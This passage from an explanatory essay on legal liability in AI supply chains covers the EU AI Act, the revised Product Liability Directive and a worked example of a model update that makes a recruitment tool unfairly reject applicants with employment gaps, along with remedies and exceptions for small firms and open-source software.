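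Regulators can therefore have an accountability horizon too. A national inspector may find that a recruitment tool treats applicants unfairly but be unable to get information about the model it uses. The Act lets the inspector ask the AI Office for help, and the Office has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. A company that builds on a model can also complain to the Office about the model's provider. These procedures should help, but an investigation that involves both authorities will probably take longer than one handled by a single authority.

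### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act's fines go to public authorities, while the revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injured people. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries must write it into national law by that date, and an injured person's claim will depend on those national laws.

A claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, some scholars had already argued for this kind of strict liability for algorithmic systems, because so many people contribute to them that it is hard to find one to blame.

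Software counts as a product under the directive whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a company that rents out a model could be liable for an application built on it. If both are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between them. A maker also remains responsible for updates under its control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) adds that a court must consider a product's foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release.

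Suppose a photo app uses a rented model to find duplicates, and after an update the app deletes a family's only wedding pictures. The family can show that the pictures disappeared on the day of the update. This makes the claim plausible, so the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If the evidence is too technical for the family to prove its case, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the family shows that they are likely. The companies can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

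A company has to disclose only the evidence it holds. If the family sued only the app maker, it might learn nothing about the model company's servers, so it would do better to sue both. Even so, the directive makes the accountability horizon much less of a problem for injured people, because they can now claim without first identifying the layer that failed.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work, such as family photos. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination in itself.

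### A recruitment tool that starts rejecting good applicants

Suppose the clothing retailer uses a recruitment tool to hire staff for its shops in the EU. A small software firm released the tool in January 2028, so the high-risk duties apply. The tool sends each application to a rented model, which scores it from 0 to 100, and the tool rejects anyone who scores below 60. The firm requested the model by its general name rather than a dated version. In March, the model company updates the model, and the new version gives lower scores to people with employment gaps.

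Each month 1,000 people apply, and 300 of them are well qualified. The tool used to reject 30 of these 300 and now rejects 120, though no component reports an error. Many of the extra 90 are women who took time off to raise children.

| Party | What it must do | How it can investigate | What it can repair | What it may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Keep its information for customers up to date and honour its written agreement | Examine the model and its training | Restore the old version | Fines, or damages for breach of contract |
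| Tool maker | Monitor the tool and report serious incidents | Score past applications with both versions | Switch versions or change the cut-off | Fines, or damages to the retailer |
| Retailer | Oversee the tool and suspend it if risks emerge | Compare rejection rates by month and by sex | Have staff read the rejected applications | Compensation to applicants, or fines |

The tool maker has the best chance of finding the cause, but only if it saved past applications and can still use the old version of the model. It has a duty to monitor the tool, so it should notice that the rejection rate has jumped. If the tool has broken discrimination law, this is likely to count as a serious incident, which the tool maker must report to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The retailer can't see the scoring model, but it can stop using the tool, and only the retailer can offer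 a rejected applicant an interview.

It is less certain that the model company broke any rule. It had to keep its general description of the model up to date, but that description probably never mentioned how the model scores employment gaps, so the written agreement matters a great deal. If the firm had negotiated 30 days' notice of any update, it could have tested the new version on old applications and found the problem before anyone lost a job.

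The applicants have the least information. A rejected applicant can complain to the national authority and ask the retailer to explain the tool's role in the decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amendments delay only one chapter of the Act, so they did not postpone this right to an explanation. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed chapter. An applicant rejected in early 2027 might therefore be unable to use the right.

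The Product Liability Directive would probably not help the applicants either, because missing out on a job is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. They would have to rely on discrimination and data protection law. An employer can break discrimination law with a rule that seems neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage, unless it can justify the rule. The retailer made the hiring decisions, so it would be the obvious company to sue. If it had to pay, it could try to recover the money from the tool maker, but their contract may well limit what the tool maker owes.

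Courts and regulators have so far been reluctant to excuse organisations that blame their software. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch tax authority scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of people from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. In a Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite, an airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. A tool's maker may also be liable. In 2024, a US court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, had acted as an employer's agent.

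Even a good claim might not be worth bringing. If the retailer hires 20 people a month from the 270 qualified applicants the tool used to pass, each had about a 7% chance of a job. If the job pays €24,000 a year, the expected loss over one year is about €1,800. A qualified applicant rejected in April has a 75% chance (90 out of 120) of being one of those the update affected, which reduces the expected loss to about €1,300. A court might add something for the discrimination itself, but legal costs could easily exceed the total, so applicants would probably depend on a regulator or a joint claim.

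### Stopping the harm and making up for it

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm in an AI supply chain. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. In the recruitment case, the retailer provides recourse by suspending the tool and repair by rereading the rejected applications. If it has already filled the jobs, only compensation is left.

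A company can easily mistake one of these responses for another. If the tool maker goes back to the old version in May, the tool works again, but the 180 people affected by the update in March and April still have no interview. The AI Act mostly covers prevention and recourse, and liability law covers reparation. Neither guarantees that anyone will reconsider the applications, which might be what most of the applicants want.

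Hopkins and colleagues also explain why faults are hard to trace in AI supply chains, which lack the clear divisions and spare capacity that help manufacturers isolate a faulty part. Different causes can produce the same output. One company's output may also become another's training data, so a fault can return to its source in a different form.

### Duties spread over many companies

Reed and colleagues argue that responsibility in AI supply chains has become fragmented. Regulators usually hold the company that uses the AI responsible, but its suppliers may keep the risks they know about confidential, or may not know they have created any. Some risks appear only when components interact, as with the chatbot's £50 refund limit. A law that holds the company responsible for all of these risks punishes it for things it could not have known about or controlled.

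One proposal would keep the user primarily responsible but give suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft, a major AI supplier, funded the research behind it. The proposal would put more duties on suppliers like Microsoft, so it doesn't obviously serve the company's interests, although it would leave the largest share with customers.

UK financial regulation offers a precedent. Its rules require a financial firm that outsources computing to make sure that the supplier reports important developments, cooperates with the regulator and allows inspections. Suppliers responded by offering financial firms special contract terms, because they could not sell to the industry without them. A small bank could hardly have negotiated those terms alone. The written agreements under Article 25 could have the same effect on recruitment software, particularly if an industry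 body drafts a standard version.

Reed and colleagues also warn that liability can discourage monitoring. If the retailer compares rejection rates for men and women every month, it creates a record of when it should have noticed the problem, whereas a retailer that never checks can plead ignorance. The AI Act reduces this temptation by requiring oversight and logging in their own right, but that will work only if authorities check compliance before something goes wrong.

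In the United States, California is trying to hold a model developer directly responsible. According to a summary by Blycha and colleagues, the state filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. These allegations concern OpenAI's own conduct, so the case may do little to settle who is responsible for a fault in a customer's product.

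### Small firms and open-source developers

Wider duties could overburden small companies and volunteers. For example, 2,337 Python packages depend directly on LiteLLM. If the makers of each package wanted a written agreement that took an hour, LiteLLM's developers would need more than a year of full-time work to sign them all. Blycha and colleagues warn that under strict liability for AI agents, companies may avoid using agents altogether if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

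The European rules make several exceptions for free and open-source software. The duty to sign written agreements does not apply to free, open-source tools, except general-purpose models. Providers of open-source models can skip much of the Article 53 documentation unless their models are among the most powerful. The Product Liability Directive excludes free software developed outside any business. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for the defects.

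Small firms also get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is whichever is lower, so the maker of the recruitment tool, with a turnover of €2 million, could be fined at most €60,000.

Legal duties on large suppliers can also reduce the work that small customers have to do. Suppose 5,000 small firms build on one model, and each spends 20 hours a year checking for unannounced changes. The model company could save them much of those 100,000 hours by announcing each change. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large providers typically offer contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, so small firms are unlikely to get such notices by asking and need a legal duty on the supplier to make up for their lack of bargaining power.

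The exception for open-source tools leaves a gap, since the attack on LiteLLM began with a free security scanner. But a company can keep a free tool at a fixed version, read its code and delay its updates, though it can't do any of this with a rented model. It therefore seems reasonable to expect more from companies that rent out models than from volunteers who give their code away.
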